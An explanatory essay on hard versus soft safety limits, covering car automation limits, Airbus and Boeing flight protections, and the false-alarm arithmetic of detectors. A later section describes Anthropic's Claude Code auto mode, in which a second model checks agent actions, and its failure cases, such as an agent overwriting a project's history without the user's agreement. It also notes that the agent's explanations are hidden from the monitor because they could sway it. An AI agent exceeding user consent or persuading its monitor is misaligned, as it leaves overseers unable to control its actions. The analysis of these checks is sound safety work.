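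The same review describes emergency departments where software would not release certain drugs until a pharmacist approved them. The rule caused dangerous delays, and some patients were harmed. The departments then let staff override the stop in an emergency but still required a pharmacist's approval for everything else. This keeps most of the protection for ordinary orders, but it depends on staff not calling every order an emergency.

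### A limit in the manual: Autopilot

When a hard limit switches off driving automation, the driver can usually take over steering. False stops therefore do much less harm than they do on a hospital ward, and enforcing limits should be easier to justify. Tesla and Ford nevertheless made opposite choices about where drivers could use their systems.

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla Model S hit a truck that was crossing the road. Autopilot was on, Fortune (2017) reported. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autopilot on highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles join and leave by ramps. The road near Williston had a grass median but also junctions and private driveways. This mattered because Autopilot could not detect crossing traffic.

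The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined why Brown had been able to use Autopilot there. Tesla's software enforced conditions on the seat belt, the car's speed and whether there was a vehicle ahead. It did not enforce the condition on road type, even though the car could identify the type of road from satellite positioning, map data and speed signs. In its 2017 report, the NTSB concluded that a risk of misuse remains unless such systems restrict themselves to the conditions they were designed for. In recommendation H-17-41, it recommended that Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo build in safeguards to do this.

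The NTSB can't compel anyone to act on its recommendations. Tesla said in 2017 that it would evaluate them and would continue to be "extremely clear" with customers that drivers must stay attentive. Four years later the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the other five companies had explained what they would do but Tesla had never officially responded, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. But Tesla had told the board at another point that it considered such limits inappropriate for Autopilot because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

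That argument has some force, since a driver can see roadworks or flooding that a map doesn't show. But it assumes that drivers know the choice is theirs and know enough to make it. In a later letter to Tesla about four crash reports, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, wrote that the drivers may not have known they were responsible for selecting the operational design domain. The argument also doesn't explain why Tesla enforced the condition about seat belts but left the condition about roads to the driver.

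NHTSA did not compel makers to install the safeguards either. The NTSB had asked it to develop a way of verifying that they had done so. *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), an NTSB letter on automated driving, quotes NHTSA's reply that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method".

Tesla instead strengthened its warnings. After the Williston crash, it made the timing of Autopilot's hands-off alert depend on the type of road, but drivers could still use the system on any road with adequate lane markings. On 12 December 2023, after a long investigation, Tesla filed a recall covering every model with any version of Autopilot, as NHTSA recorded in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). NHTSA had found that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". A company could correct that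 mismatch by supervising drivers more closely or by restricting Autopilot's use. The remedy Tesla described was meant to make the warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which mode the car was in.

### A limit in the software: BlueCruise

Ford sells a similar system called BlueCruise. Its hands-free mode works only in Blue Zones, which are limited-access highways with detailed maps and suitable lane widths and curves. The NTSB did not send H-17-41 to Ford, which made no cars of this kind in 2017, but the restriction meets the recommendation. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), the NTSB called it "a beneficial safety implementation" because it does not depend on drivers obeying a manual.

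BlueCruise has a second mode that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and Ford does not limit it to Blue Zones.

| System | Where the driver can turn it on | What keeps it to suitable roads | How the car checks attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, after Tesla's changes following the Williston crash | Any road with adequate lane markings | The owner's manual | Force on the steering wheel |
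| BlueCruise, hands-free | Blue Zones | The software | A camera that follows the driver's eyes |
| BlueCruise, hands on the wheel | Most roads with suitable lane markings | The driver's judgement, apart from checks on lanes and curves | The camera and force on the steering wheel |

On an ordinary road, a Ford driver can therefore still use automated steering and speed control, much as a Tesla driver could. The NTSB was less happy with this hands-on mode, noting that drivers could use it in more challenging and possibly unsuitable conditions. Hands-free mode also has a top cruising speed of 80 mph, but if the driver accelerates past that, BlueCruise doesn't turn off. It switches to hands-on mode, which has a maximum of 113 mph.

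When a Ford leaves a Blue Zone, a stretch of highway Ford has mapped for hands-free driving, the car keeps going and the driver only has to hold the wheel again, whereas DJI's old geofences stopped a drone from flying any further. Ford's limit also wrongly blocks hands-free driving on good highways that Ford has not mapped, but the driver loses only some convenience.

Another reason the NTSB preferred limits built into the car was its view that warnings and directives against disengagement have limited effectiveness and that a design that keeps the driver involved is a stronger approach. It also wrote that unfamiliarity with the system had not been a factor in any of its investigations of partial automation. That is hard to reconcile with its 2017 report, which attributed to Brown "a lack of understanding of system limitations". The inconsistency matters little for this comparison, because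 the system will run on the wrong road unless the software prevents it, whether the driver hasn't read the manual or has read it and ignored it.

### Two fatal crashes on permitted roads

The location limit did not prevent two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode, and both were in Blue Zones.

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford's driver had been looking mostly at the central screen, probably for directions to a charging station. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is impaired, which may be why he had stopped.

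The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A driver had stopped behind a car that had broken down in the left lane. A Ford hit the rear car at 72.4 mph. Roadside signs had lowered the speed limit there from 55 mph to 45. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The NTSB found that the Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using her phone.

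Neither the drivers nor their cars braked. In the 30 seconds before impact, both drivers had received an alert to look at the road, though the camera then classed both as attentive until the impact. In each case, the driver of a car ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicles, so an attentive driver could have avoided them.

Ford had confined hands-free driving to roads where the car could steer well. But the danger in both crashes came from the combination of a stationary vehicle, darkness and high speed, not from a failure to stay in lane, and restricting the feature to approved highways did not prevent that combination. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for a stationary vehicle when the car was traveling above 65 mph, because it might mistake a sign or a bridge for one and brake for no reason. Yet drivers could use hands-free mode at up to 80 mph. Between those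 two speeds, only automatic emergency braking could have stopped the car, and Ford told investigators it would not expect the current generation of that technology to react in such conditions.

Both Fords were therefore in the area where Ford allowed hands-free driving, but in conditions that their collision systems could not handle. A hard limit protects people only from the danger that its designers chose to measure, and this one measured location. Ford told drivers in the owner's manual that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not specifically warn them that the car would ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

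A related problem arose in the work zone, where construction had narrowed the lanes to 11 feet. That still met Ford's requirement for a Blue Zone, so hands-free mode stayed available. The car's map still gave the speed limit as 55 mph. Ford offered an optional cruise control that adjusts to the speed limit and gives priority to the signs its camera reads, so it should have picked up the 45 mph limit. But drivers could set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. At that setting, it would have held the car to 65 mph if it had read the signs. If it had relied on the map, it would have allowed 75 mph, which is faster than the car was going. The NTSB inferred from the car's speed that the driver had not turned this feature on.

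These crashes don't show that the location limit is useless, because investigators examine only the crashes that happen. They don't see the cases where a driver avoided a crash by paying attention because the car would not go hands-free on a road with crossing traffic. Measuring the benefit would require comparing crash rates in similar cars with and without the limit, allowing for differences in the roads people drive on.

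### The further limits the board wanted

The NTSB responded by asking for more enforcement. Besides better monitoring of drivers, it wanted several limits on what a car with partial automation would allow:

- Ford should change BlueCruise in new vehicles so that it works only while automatic emergency braking is on. Drivers could switch the braking off and go on using BlueCruise.
- Ford should also require the cruise control that follows speed limits, with a smaller margin for exceeding them that takes account of the traffic, the road and what the system can handle.
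- The US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what each system can do. The board called Ford's 113 mph "clearly excessive".
- NHTSA should require new vehicles to detect alcohol impairment and to prevent or limit driving when they find it. The board had made this recommendation before and repeated it.

The first of these would close a gap the investigators noticed, but it would not have changed either crash, because emergency braking was on in both cars and did not react. The speed limits relate more closely to the evidence. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the Philadelphia car's collision systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the force of the impact. It acknowledged that the 20 mph margin lets drivers take responsibility for their own speed. But a driver choosing a speed would also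 have to know how well the car detects a stopped vehicle at night, and the board did not think expecting that was an effective safety strategy.

Lower speed caps would have helped less in San Antonio, where the car was only about 5 mph over the speed limit. A 65 mph cap would have kept the car within the range where cruise control can respond to stationary vehicles, but even in that range it responds only if the object is identified as a hazard with enough confidence. On a 70 mph highway, the cap would also keep the car below the speed limit, and some drivers would probably switch to a mode without it. Ford would then have to decide whether to apply the same cap to that mode.

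Detecting alcohol would address a cause of the Philadelphia crash that no map or speed setting could, but it would also be the most intrusive limit on the list. A car that wrongly detects alcohol and won't start may leave a sober person stranded, whereas a driver wrongly refused hands-free mode can still drive home.

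## Who may override a limit: the case of flight controls

An airline crew in an emergency may have only the control that the software allows, whereas a driver refused hands-free mode can still drive manually. Aircraft makers must therefore decide years in advance whether a pilot may exceed a limit. Airbus and Boeing decided differently, and investigators have since documented how both designs behave when something goes wrong.

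### The flight envelope and fly-by-wire

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it stays controllable and intact. Four quantities matter most here:

- Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Past a critical angle the wing stalls, meaning that it loses much of its lift.
- Load factor is lift divided by weight, measured in g. It is 1 g in level flight and rises when the pilot pulls up. Engineers design airliners for 2.5 g, and US rules require a further 50% before the structure fails.
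- Bank is how far the aircraft leans to one side. The steeper the bank, the more lift the aircraft needs to hold its height.
- Speed has a lower limit, where the wing stalls, and an upper one, where air loads threaten control and the structure.

In older airliners, mechanical and hydraulic links connect the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's inputs and send electrical signals to the devices that move those surfaces. This lets the manufacturer add flight envelope protection, which is software that prevents the aircraft from exceeding its safe limits or makes exceeding them harder. The Airbus A320 brought this technology into wide use in 1988, and Boeing delivered its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, in 1995.

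### What happens when the pilot pulls fully back

Suppose an alarm tells the crew that they are about to hit a hillside, and the pilot pulls the controls all the way back.

When an Airbus is in normal law, the control mode used when its systems are healthy, computers translate the position of the pilot's sidestick into movements of the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. At high speed the wing could produce more than 2.5 g, so when the pilot pulls fully back, the computers raise the nose until the load reaches 2.5 g and hold it there. As the aircraft slows, the angle of attack grows. Past a threshold, the stick commands that angle directly, and pulling fully back gives the largest angle the software permits. Airbus generally sets this maximum below the angle of greatest lift, according to Niedermeier and Lambregts in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*. The software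 also retracts the speed brakes and applies take-off thrust. However hard the pilot pulls, the aircraft should neither stall nor exceed its design load.

The 777 has a full-sized control column that gets heavier to pull as the aircraft nears its limits. Below a certain speed, the pilot can no longer trim the aircraft to hold its speed without pressure on the controls, and so must keep pulling to fly that slowly. Closer to the stall, the force rises more steeply, a mark on the display shows how far the nose can safely go up, and the column shakes. A pilot who keeps pulling can still stall the aircraft. The pilot can also exceed 2.5 g, and only the heavier column indicates when that happens. A guarded overhead switch, which has no Airbus equivalent, turns off the main flight computers and connects the pilot's controls directly to the control surfaces.

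Airbus uses hard limits and Boeing soft ones, partly because of other engineering decisions. Airbus's control software removes an aircraft's natural tendency to return to its trimmed speed. Certification rules require that tendency, so Airbus had to add protections that restore it at the edges of the flight envelope. Boeing kept the tendency throughout the envelope. Airbus may also have had little choice because a small sidestick may be poorly suited to signalling a limit through rising force.

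### The arguments and a flight test

In *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999), John Lauber, who then ran Airbus's safety office in Washington, defended hard limits. He argued that most fatal accidents happened because pilots lost control or flew a working aircraft into the ground, and that Airbus had designed its software to prevent both. With a hard limit, a pilot facing a hillside can immediately demand the maximum the software allows, without worrying about stalling or breaking a wing. Lauber added that few pilots experience anything near 2.5 g in training, so flying beyond it would be unfamiliar to them.

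Captain Ron Rogers argued the opposite for the Air Line Pilots Association, the US pilots' union, in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999). He wrote that a designer who blocks the pilot assumes that no unforeseen emergency will ever arise. His example was an A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. The software allowed reverse thrust only when it sensed weight on both main wheels. Because the aircraft was skimming over the water, the software locked out the braking systems when the crew needed them. The aircraft ran out of runway. Rogers also objected to the load limit, pointing out that hitting the ground damages an aircraft more than overstressing it does. He cited the federal rule that makes the pilot in command the final authority over the flight, but that argument is about who should decide and doesn't depend on whether overrides save lives.

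Rogers and colleagues from the union then tested both designs. They flew an A330 and a 777 in a gentle descent and pulled up as if to avoid the ground, first at about the rate airlines taught and then much harder.

| Aircraft | Height lost, gentle pull | Height lost, hard pull | Time below starting height, gentle pull | Time below starting height, hard pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, set for landing | 75 ft | 35 ft | 7.8 s | 5.3 s |
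| A330, flaps and wheels up | 68 ft | 40 ft | 5.7 s | 3.4 s |
| 777, set for landing | 50 ft | 67 ft | 5.7 s | 4.8 s |
| 777, flaps and wheels up | 80 ft | 60 ft | 4.7 s | 3.1 s |

The union gave two sets of heights for the A330's landing test. The table uses the set from the plotted flight data, and the other set shows a smaller improvement, from 82 feet to 52. The two aircraft also flew at different weights and speeds, so the useful comparison is between the gentle and hard pulls within each row.

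Pulling hard helped the A330 both times, and the pilots only had to hold the stick against its stop. In the 777, it helped once, but in the landing test the aircraft lost more height at first. In another 777 run, the pilot pulled the nose up to 30 degrees, which set off the stick shaker. The aircraft gained 900 feet and then stopped climbing, at 105 knots with full thrust, because the pull had used up its speed.

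Rogers reported that soft limits had shown no distinct advantage and that pilots got more consistent results in the A330. His team still preferred soft limits, which they called a "subjective judgement", because an emergency might arise that the designers had not foreseen. The test couldn't show whether soft limits would help in such a case, because it involved avoiding the ground, an emergency both makers had planned for.

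### When the limit was there, and when it was not

In January 2009 geese wrecked both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, an A320 that had just left New York, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. He had started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, although the crew never reached that step in their checklist. The NTSB concluded that this kept the aircraft in normal law, the flight-control mode that provides stall protection.

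The captain needed that protection because, in the last 200 feet, the aircraft was flying 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that gives a proper margin above the stall. The spoken low-speed warning did not sound because ground-proximity alarms took priority. The NTSB wrote, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, that the protections let the captain pull fully back "without the risk of stalling the airplane". The hard limit worked when the crew were overloaded and the low-speed warning was suppressed.

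In the last 50 feet, the same software also reduced the aircraft's response to the captain's final pulls on the stick, although the angle of attack was still about 3.5 degrees below the permitted maximum. Just before touchdown a pilot raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* states that the protection "inhibited the flare". The aircraft hit the water at 12.5 feet per second, more than three times the rate Airbus had assumed for a water landing, and the rear fuselage broke open. Everyone survived. With a soft limit, the captain might have landed more gently or stalled just above the river.

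Accidents are easier to interpret when the aircraft had no working protection. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, which killed 848 people. None involved a fly-by-wire aircraft. Soon after those figures appeared, two Airbuses stalled and crashed, one near Perpignan in 2008 and the other, Air France Flight 447, into the Atlantic in 2009. In both, ice had disabled sensors and the stall protection wasn't working. The crew of Flight 447 heard a stall warning and did not act on it.

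### A crew that went past the limit and lived

The best-known case for letting pilots exceed a design limit involves a Boeing 747SP without fly-by-wire controls. In 1985 a China Airlines crew was crossing the Pacific at 41,000 feet when one engine failed. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further and disconnected. The aircraft rolled over and fell to 9,000 feet in about two minutes. During the dive the crew pulled more than 5 g, twice the design limit. The forces tore off large parts of the tail, but the crew regained control and landed in San Francisco.

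At a given speed, pulling out of a dive at 5 g takes less than half the height needed at 2.5 g. The freedom to pull harder can therefore matter a great deal, but this case doesn't show that it did. The crew levelled out with 9,000 feet to spare, and Evans doesn't estimate how much height a 2.5 g pull would have left them. The damage also shows how near they came to destroying the aircraft. Lauber replied that an Airbus would have given up its set altitude to keep its speed, long before it fell out of control. That is plausible for this accident, but it doesn't cover an upset caused by something outside the aircraft, such as the violent wake of another airliner.

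### Qantas Flight 72: a protection that caused the dive

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending bursts of false values. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew got contradictory stall and overspeed warnings. The captain compared his display with the standby instruments, concluded that his own was unreliable and flew by the others.

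The flight control computers used some of the same false data. They took angle-of-attack readings from all three units and normally averaged the first two. When one of those differed sharply from the rest, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This method worked well except when a second false spike came exactly 1.2 seconds after the first, which happened two minutes after the fault began. The stall protection reacted to the false angle and pushed the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds.

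The dive threw people without seat belts against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their belts undone, despite the routine advice to keep them fastened. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, reported in *In-flight upset* (2011) that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

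The captain could ignore a false warning but not a false activation of the protection. The protection also moved the aircraft without any command. A hard limit that can do this needs better evidence than one that only blocks commands that exceed it.

An override switch would have done little to stop the first dive, because the computers' command lasted less than two seconds. It might have prevented the second dive if the crew had known what to switch off. By then they had received messages about faults in a navigation unit and in the flight control computers, but none about the stall protection. A message that the protections were lost appeared only after the second dive, and the captain then flew by hand and landed safely.

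The ATSB found no other case of this flaw affecting an aircraft's path in more than 28 million flight hours, and Airbus redesigned the method. Soft limits would not have removed the underlying problem, that any fly-by-wire aircraft acts on sensor data. In 2005, a 777 climbing near Perth pitched up to nearly 20 degrees after its software resumed using an accelerometer that had already failed.

### Why accident rates cannot settle it

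Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents are 89% rarer in the latest generation of airliners, which have envelope protection. Because Airbus counts Boeing's 777 and 787 among the protected types, the figure may show that some kind of protection helps, but it can't show whether Airbus's or Boeing's kind is better. The count of stall accidents can't show this either, because the 777 was also in service for most of those years.

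Comparing Airbus's accident record with Boeing's would not isolate the effect of hard limits. Many Boeings, including the 737, don't have full fly-by-wire controls. By about 2012 Airbus had delivered some 6,300 fly-by-wire airliners and Boeing about 1,000. Most of the Airbuses were from the A320 family, which flies many short trips, while the Boeings were long-haul aircraft. Airlines also differ in their training, routes and maintenance. Fatal accidents are so rare that one or two can change a type's record, and the crashes near Perpignan and over the Atlantic would count against Airbus although its hard limits were not working. Accident records also leave out stalls that the software prevented. Recordings of how often crews reach a limit, and what happens next, would be better evidence.

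### Designs in between

Force feedback, such as Boeing's heavier column, can also accompany a hard limit. In *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016) tested a sidestick that stiffened near the edge of the envelope and vibrated close to a stall. Their software also recalculated the hard limits during flight and displayed some of them. Recalculation matters in icing because ice lowers the angle at which a wing stalls, while a conventional Airbus limit does not change. In one simulator run with fixed limits, the aircraft briefly exceeded its true stall angle without reaching the software's limit.

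Seven airline pilots flew with the old and new systems. In icing, they kept significantly larger margins with the new one. In windshear, a sudden change of wind, it made no measurable difference because the pilots followed the recovery procedure they had learned. The researchers changed the limits, the display and the stick together, so the trial can't show how much the stick contributed. The pilots ranked the speed limit on the display as more useful than the same limit felt through the stick.

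**Limits that relax when sensors disagree.** When an Airbus's computers detect certain combinations of faults, they switch from normal law to a backup mode. In one such mode, alternate law, the stall and bank protections can be lost while the load limit remains. This is reasonable because a protection acting on false data can be dangerous, as Flight 72 showed. But the computers have to recognize that the data are false. Near Perpignan, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen in similar positions, so the software rejected the readings from the one that worked. The crew slowed down on purpose to check that the stall protection would engage, but it didn't. Over the Atlantic, the computers did detect the bad speed data, and the switch to the backup mode left a confused crew without stall protection.

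Rogers wanted to keep Airbus's hard limits but let pilots override them. He told Evans that a button on the sidestick could allow 3 g on the first press and 3.5 g on the second. Lauber objected that another half g could turn the beginnings of a stall into a real one, but a button that raised only the load limit and left the angle-of-attack limit in place would largely avoid that. His other objection, that nobody had the data to write a procedure for using the button, is harder to answer. Other aircraft already had overrides for narrower purposes. MD-90 pilots could push the throttles through a bar to get emergency thrust, and the Embraer 145 had a button that disabled the device that pushes the nose down near a stall. The F-16 fighter got a manual override after its hard limits kept pilots from escaping a kind of stall that its designers had not predicted.

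Hospitals let a pharmacist or senior physician release a blocked order, and a cockpit also has a second expert present. But none of the overrides that Rogers described requires the second pilot's consent, probably for lack of time. A ground-proximity alarm may sound only five seconds before impact. Requiring a second pilot's agreement would suit slower decisions, such as whether to shut down a suspect flight computer in cruise.

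### What depends on training

A hard limit seems to leave the pilot with less to do, but only if the pilot knows it is there and trusts it. Rogers found that until the union's tests, no US airline followed Airbus's advice to pull fully back when about to hit the ground. None thought it prudent, so their crews flew as if the hard limits did not exist. United Airlines changed its procedure after the tests. Ten years later, Airbus's training material still didn't tell pilots that the stall protection could weaken their inputs, as it did over the Hudson.

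Pilots also have to notice when a protection starts or stops working. In 2000 turbulence triggered the stall protection of an A340 over the North Atlantic. The aircraft climbed 2,400 feet, through the altitude of another airliner nearby, while the crew made no input for 18 seconds. A slight push on the stick would have ended the climb, but no sound or message had indicated that the protection was active. Normal law had always trimmed the aircraft for the Perpignan crew, and when it disengaged they never trimmed by hand, although the display showed a message to do so. Niedermeier and Lambregts point out that airline pilots do badly when procedures change suddenly under stress.

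Soft limits require a different skill, because the pilot has to fly close to the aircraft's limits by feel. The 777 got too slow even with experienced evaluators at the controls. Anyone who can override a limit also needs practice deciding when to do so. Airline pilots can get that practice in a simulator, but most drivers and drone owners never get the chance.

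## Detection errors and the cost of blocking or warning

A system can block or warn about only what it detects. Airbus's stall protection acted on false data aboard Qantas Flight 72 and failed to act on another flight near Perpignan. Detectors in cars and AI systems make the same two kinds of error, false stops and missed cases. Whether a maker should block or warn depends largely on how often each error occurs and how much harm it does.

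### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a fixed rule that compares a measurement with a limit, for example a drone's position with a map or a car's speed with a cap. Engineers can test such a rule thoroughly, and users can learn it. The rule fails when the limit doesn't match the danger. The NTSB noted that BlueCruise had no way to respond to the harder conditions in the Philadelphia work zone, for example by alerting the driver sooner.

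Fixed rules for computer commands are also easy to get wrong. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can write rules that let it run certain commands without asking. A rule that allows every Python command is broader than it sounds, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that sets such rules aside, and concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

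A statistical test can catch uses that nobody thought to list. It measures how far an input is from the system's training data, or how confident the system is in its answer, and flags the input when that number crosses a threshold. A program that reads chest X-rays could use such a test to reject a picture of a knee. But *CHASE* (2026), a paper on when a model should decline to answer, points out that a confidence score doesn't distinguish between an ordinary mistake, an unfamiliar input and too little evidence. These problems need different responses. For example, someone should retake a blurred X-ray but send the picture of a knee elsewhere.

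*Removable Defects* (2026), which analyses the economics of deliberately limiting what an AI system can do, argues that the detector for out-of-scope tasks has to be a separate function, because a threshold on the system's own confidence is not the best test. It also argues that recognizing an out-of-scope task takes much less work than solving one, because the evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy wanted. Cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.01% would take about twice as much evidence. That result assumes the detector can keep collecting independent evidence, but one short request may not contain enough.

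The third option is to have a model judge whether a request, or an action an agent is about to take, is acceptable. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model judges actions that fixed rules have not already allowed. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the second model assesses what the script would do, which a list of forbidden commands could not do reliably.

In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the second model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic shows the second model only the user's messages and the agent's commands, because the agent's explanations might persuade it to approve something. As a result, the second model can't always tell whether the agent looked up the name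 of a job or made it up.

### Ford's driver camera

Many detectors measure a proxy because they can't measure what matters. Tesla's sensor measured force on the steering wheel. Ford's camera measures where the driver's eyes point, which is much closer to attention, but it failed in both BlueCruise crashes.

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system alerted drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and each look at the road restarted the timer. He could therefore spend four of the five seconds looking at the screen while the system classed him as attentive. None of his glances at the screen exceeded the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car displays. The danger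 came from repeated glances with little time watching the road between them, and the timer did not record that pattern.

In Philadelphia, the camera placed the driver's gaze on the windshield for the whole five seconds, but a still image showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators later put another driver in the same position in the same model of car and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system logged his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time, though it correctly recognized when he looked just below the windshield. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't see anything between the wheel and the windshield, and it can't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone in the same direction.

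Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, has stricter requirements for its top ratings. A car must respond when the driver looks away for three seconds straight or for a total of ten seconds in any thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so he would have exceeded the ten-second limit. Euro NCAP also requires cars to detect a phone held at the top of the wheel.

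The NTSB asked Ford to make similar changes. Ford told reporters that it would seriously consider the recommendations and that the board had found no defect in how BlueCruise functioned, according to CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*. The camera did work as Ford designed it, but the design was too lenient. Even under stricter rules, the camera would measure where the driver looks, not attention itself, and a drunk or daydreaming driver can look at the road for two seconds without taking it in.

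### Can language models predict their own refusals?

A language model might avoid this problem by reporting on itself. If it knew in advance that it would refuse a request, or that it was unsure, the system could tell the user early or pass the request to a person. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested whether four models, all since replaced by newer ones, could predict their own refusals. Each model read a request and predicted whether it would refuse, rating its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation that didn't include the prediction. The test used 300 requests, each in three wordings, on subjects such as weapons, fraud and self-harm.

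| Model | All predictions correct | Correct on requests it usually answered | Correct on requests it usually refused | Correct when most confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 76.3% |

The two middle columns cover requests near the boundary, which the model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. Each request had three wordings, and the model normally refused one or two of them, so always guessing the more common outcome for each request would be right about two times in three. GPT-5.2 did about that well, and Llama did no better. An early warning would be most useful for these requests, because a model's response to an obviously harmless question is easy to predict.

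Confidence ratings helped identify reliable predictions from some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest rating to 85% of its predictions, and a system could have relied on those and sent the rest to a person. This would not have worked with GPT-5.2, which gave its highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions. Llama separated the requests it would refuse from the others about as well as Claude did, but it predicted refusal far too often, and its confidence ratings were of little use in judging which predictions were correct.

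Gondil measured only whether models could predict their own behavior, and a model can correctly predict a refusal that is a mistake. The test also concerned harmful requests, so it doesn't show how well models predict refusals of requests outside their scope, such as when a bank's assistant declines a question about a rash.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false stops when dangerous actions are rare. In Anthropic's tests, the second model in auto mode caught 83% of dangerous actions and flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. The table applies those rates to a million actions, under three assumptions about how common dangerous actions are.

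| Dangerous actions | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |

The detector is equally good in every row, and false stops stay near 4,000. Only the number of dangerous actions changes. Anthropic did not publish how common dangerous actions are in ordinary use, so nobody outside the company can say which row is closest to it. The 83% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 70% and 90%.

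A designer can catch more dangerous actions by flagging more actions. Auto mode first runs a quick check, which missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower check then reviews whatever the quick one flagged. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, using the quick check alone instead of both would catch about 104 more dangerous actions per million actions, but would wrongly flag about 81,000 more harmless ones. That is almost 800 extra false flags for each extra dangerous action caught, and only about 1% of all the quick check's flags would be correct.

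The same arithmetic applies to a hard limit that Congress has already ordered. In 2021 it gave NHTSA three years to write a rule requiring new cars to detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. NHTSA has not written the rule. Its report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), explains that no technology on the market detects alcohol accurately without the driver's active cooperation. The report cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving a year in the United States, or roughly one episode per 1,800 trips.

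A detector that was right 99.9% of the time about both drunk and sober drivers would stop nearly all drunk trips. It would also stop about 227 million sober trips a year, so only 36% of its stops would be correct. Someone who drove three times a day would face a false stop about once a year. NHTSA estimated fewer errors at this accuracy, "millions to tens of millions", but did not show its calculation.

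### When blocking costs less than warning

A low share of correct flags doesn't by itself rule out blocking. The choice also depends on what each error costs and on how users respond to a warning. For a use that the detector has flagged, let:

- *p* be the chance that the use is harmful
- *L* be the loss if a harmful use goes ahead
- *B* be the benefit lost when a harmless use does not go ahead
- *h* be the chance that a warned user stops when the use is harmful
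- *f* be the chance that a warned user stops when the use is harmless.

Blocking prevents the loss from every harmful use but gives up the benefit of every harmless one. Warning does some of each.

| Response | Average cost if the use is harmful | Average cost if the use is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 0 | *B* |
| Warn | (1 − *h*)*L* | *fB* |

Weighting each cost by its probability gives (1 − *p*)*B* for blocking and *p*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fB* for warning. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

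*p*(1 − *h*)*L* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B*.

The left side is the harm that would occur with a warning but not with a block, and the right side is the benefit that would be lost with a block but not with a warning.

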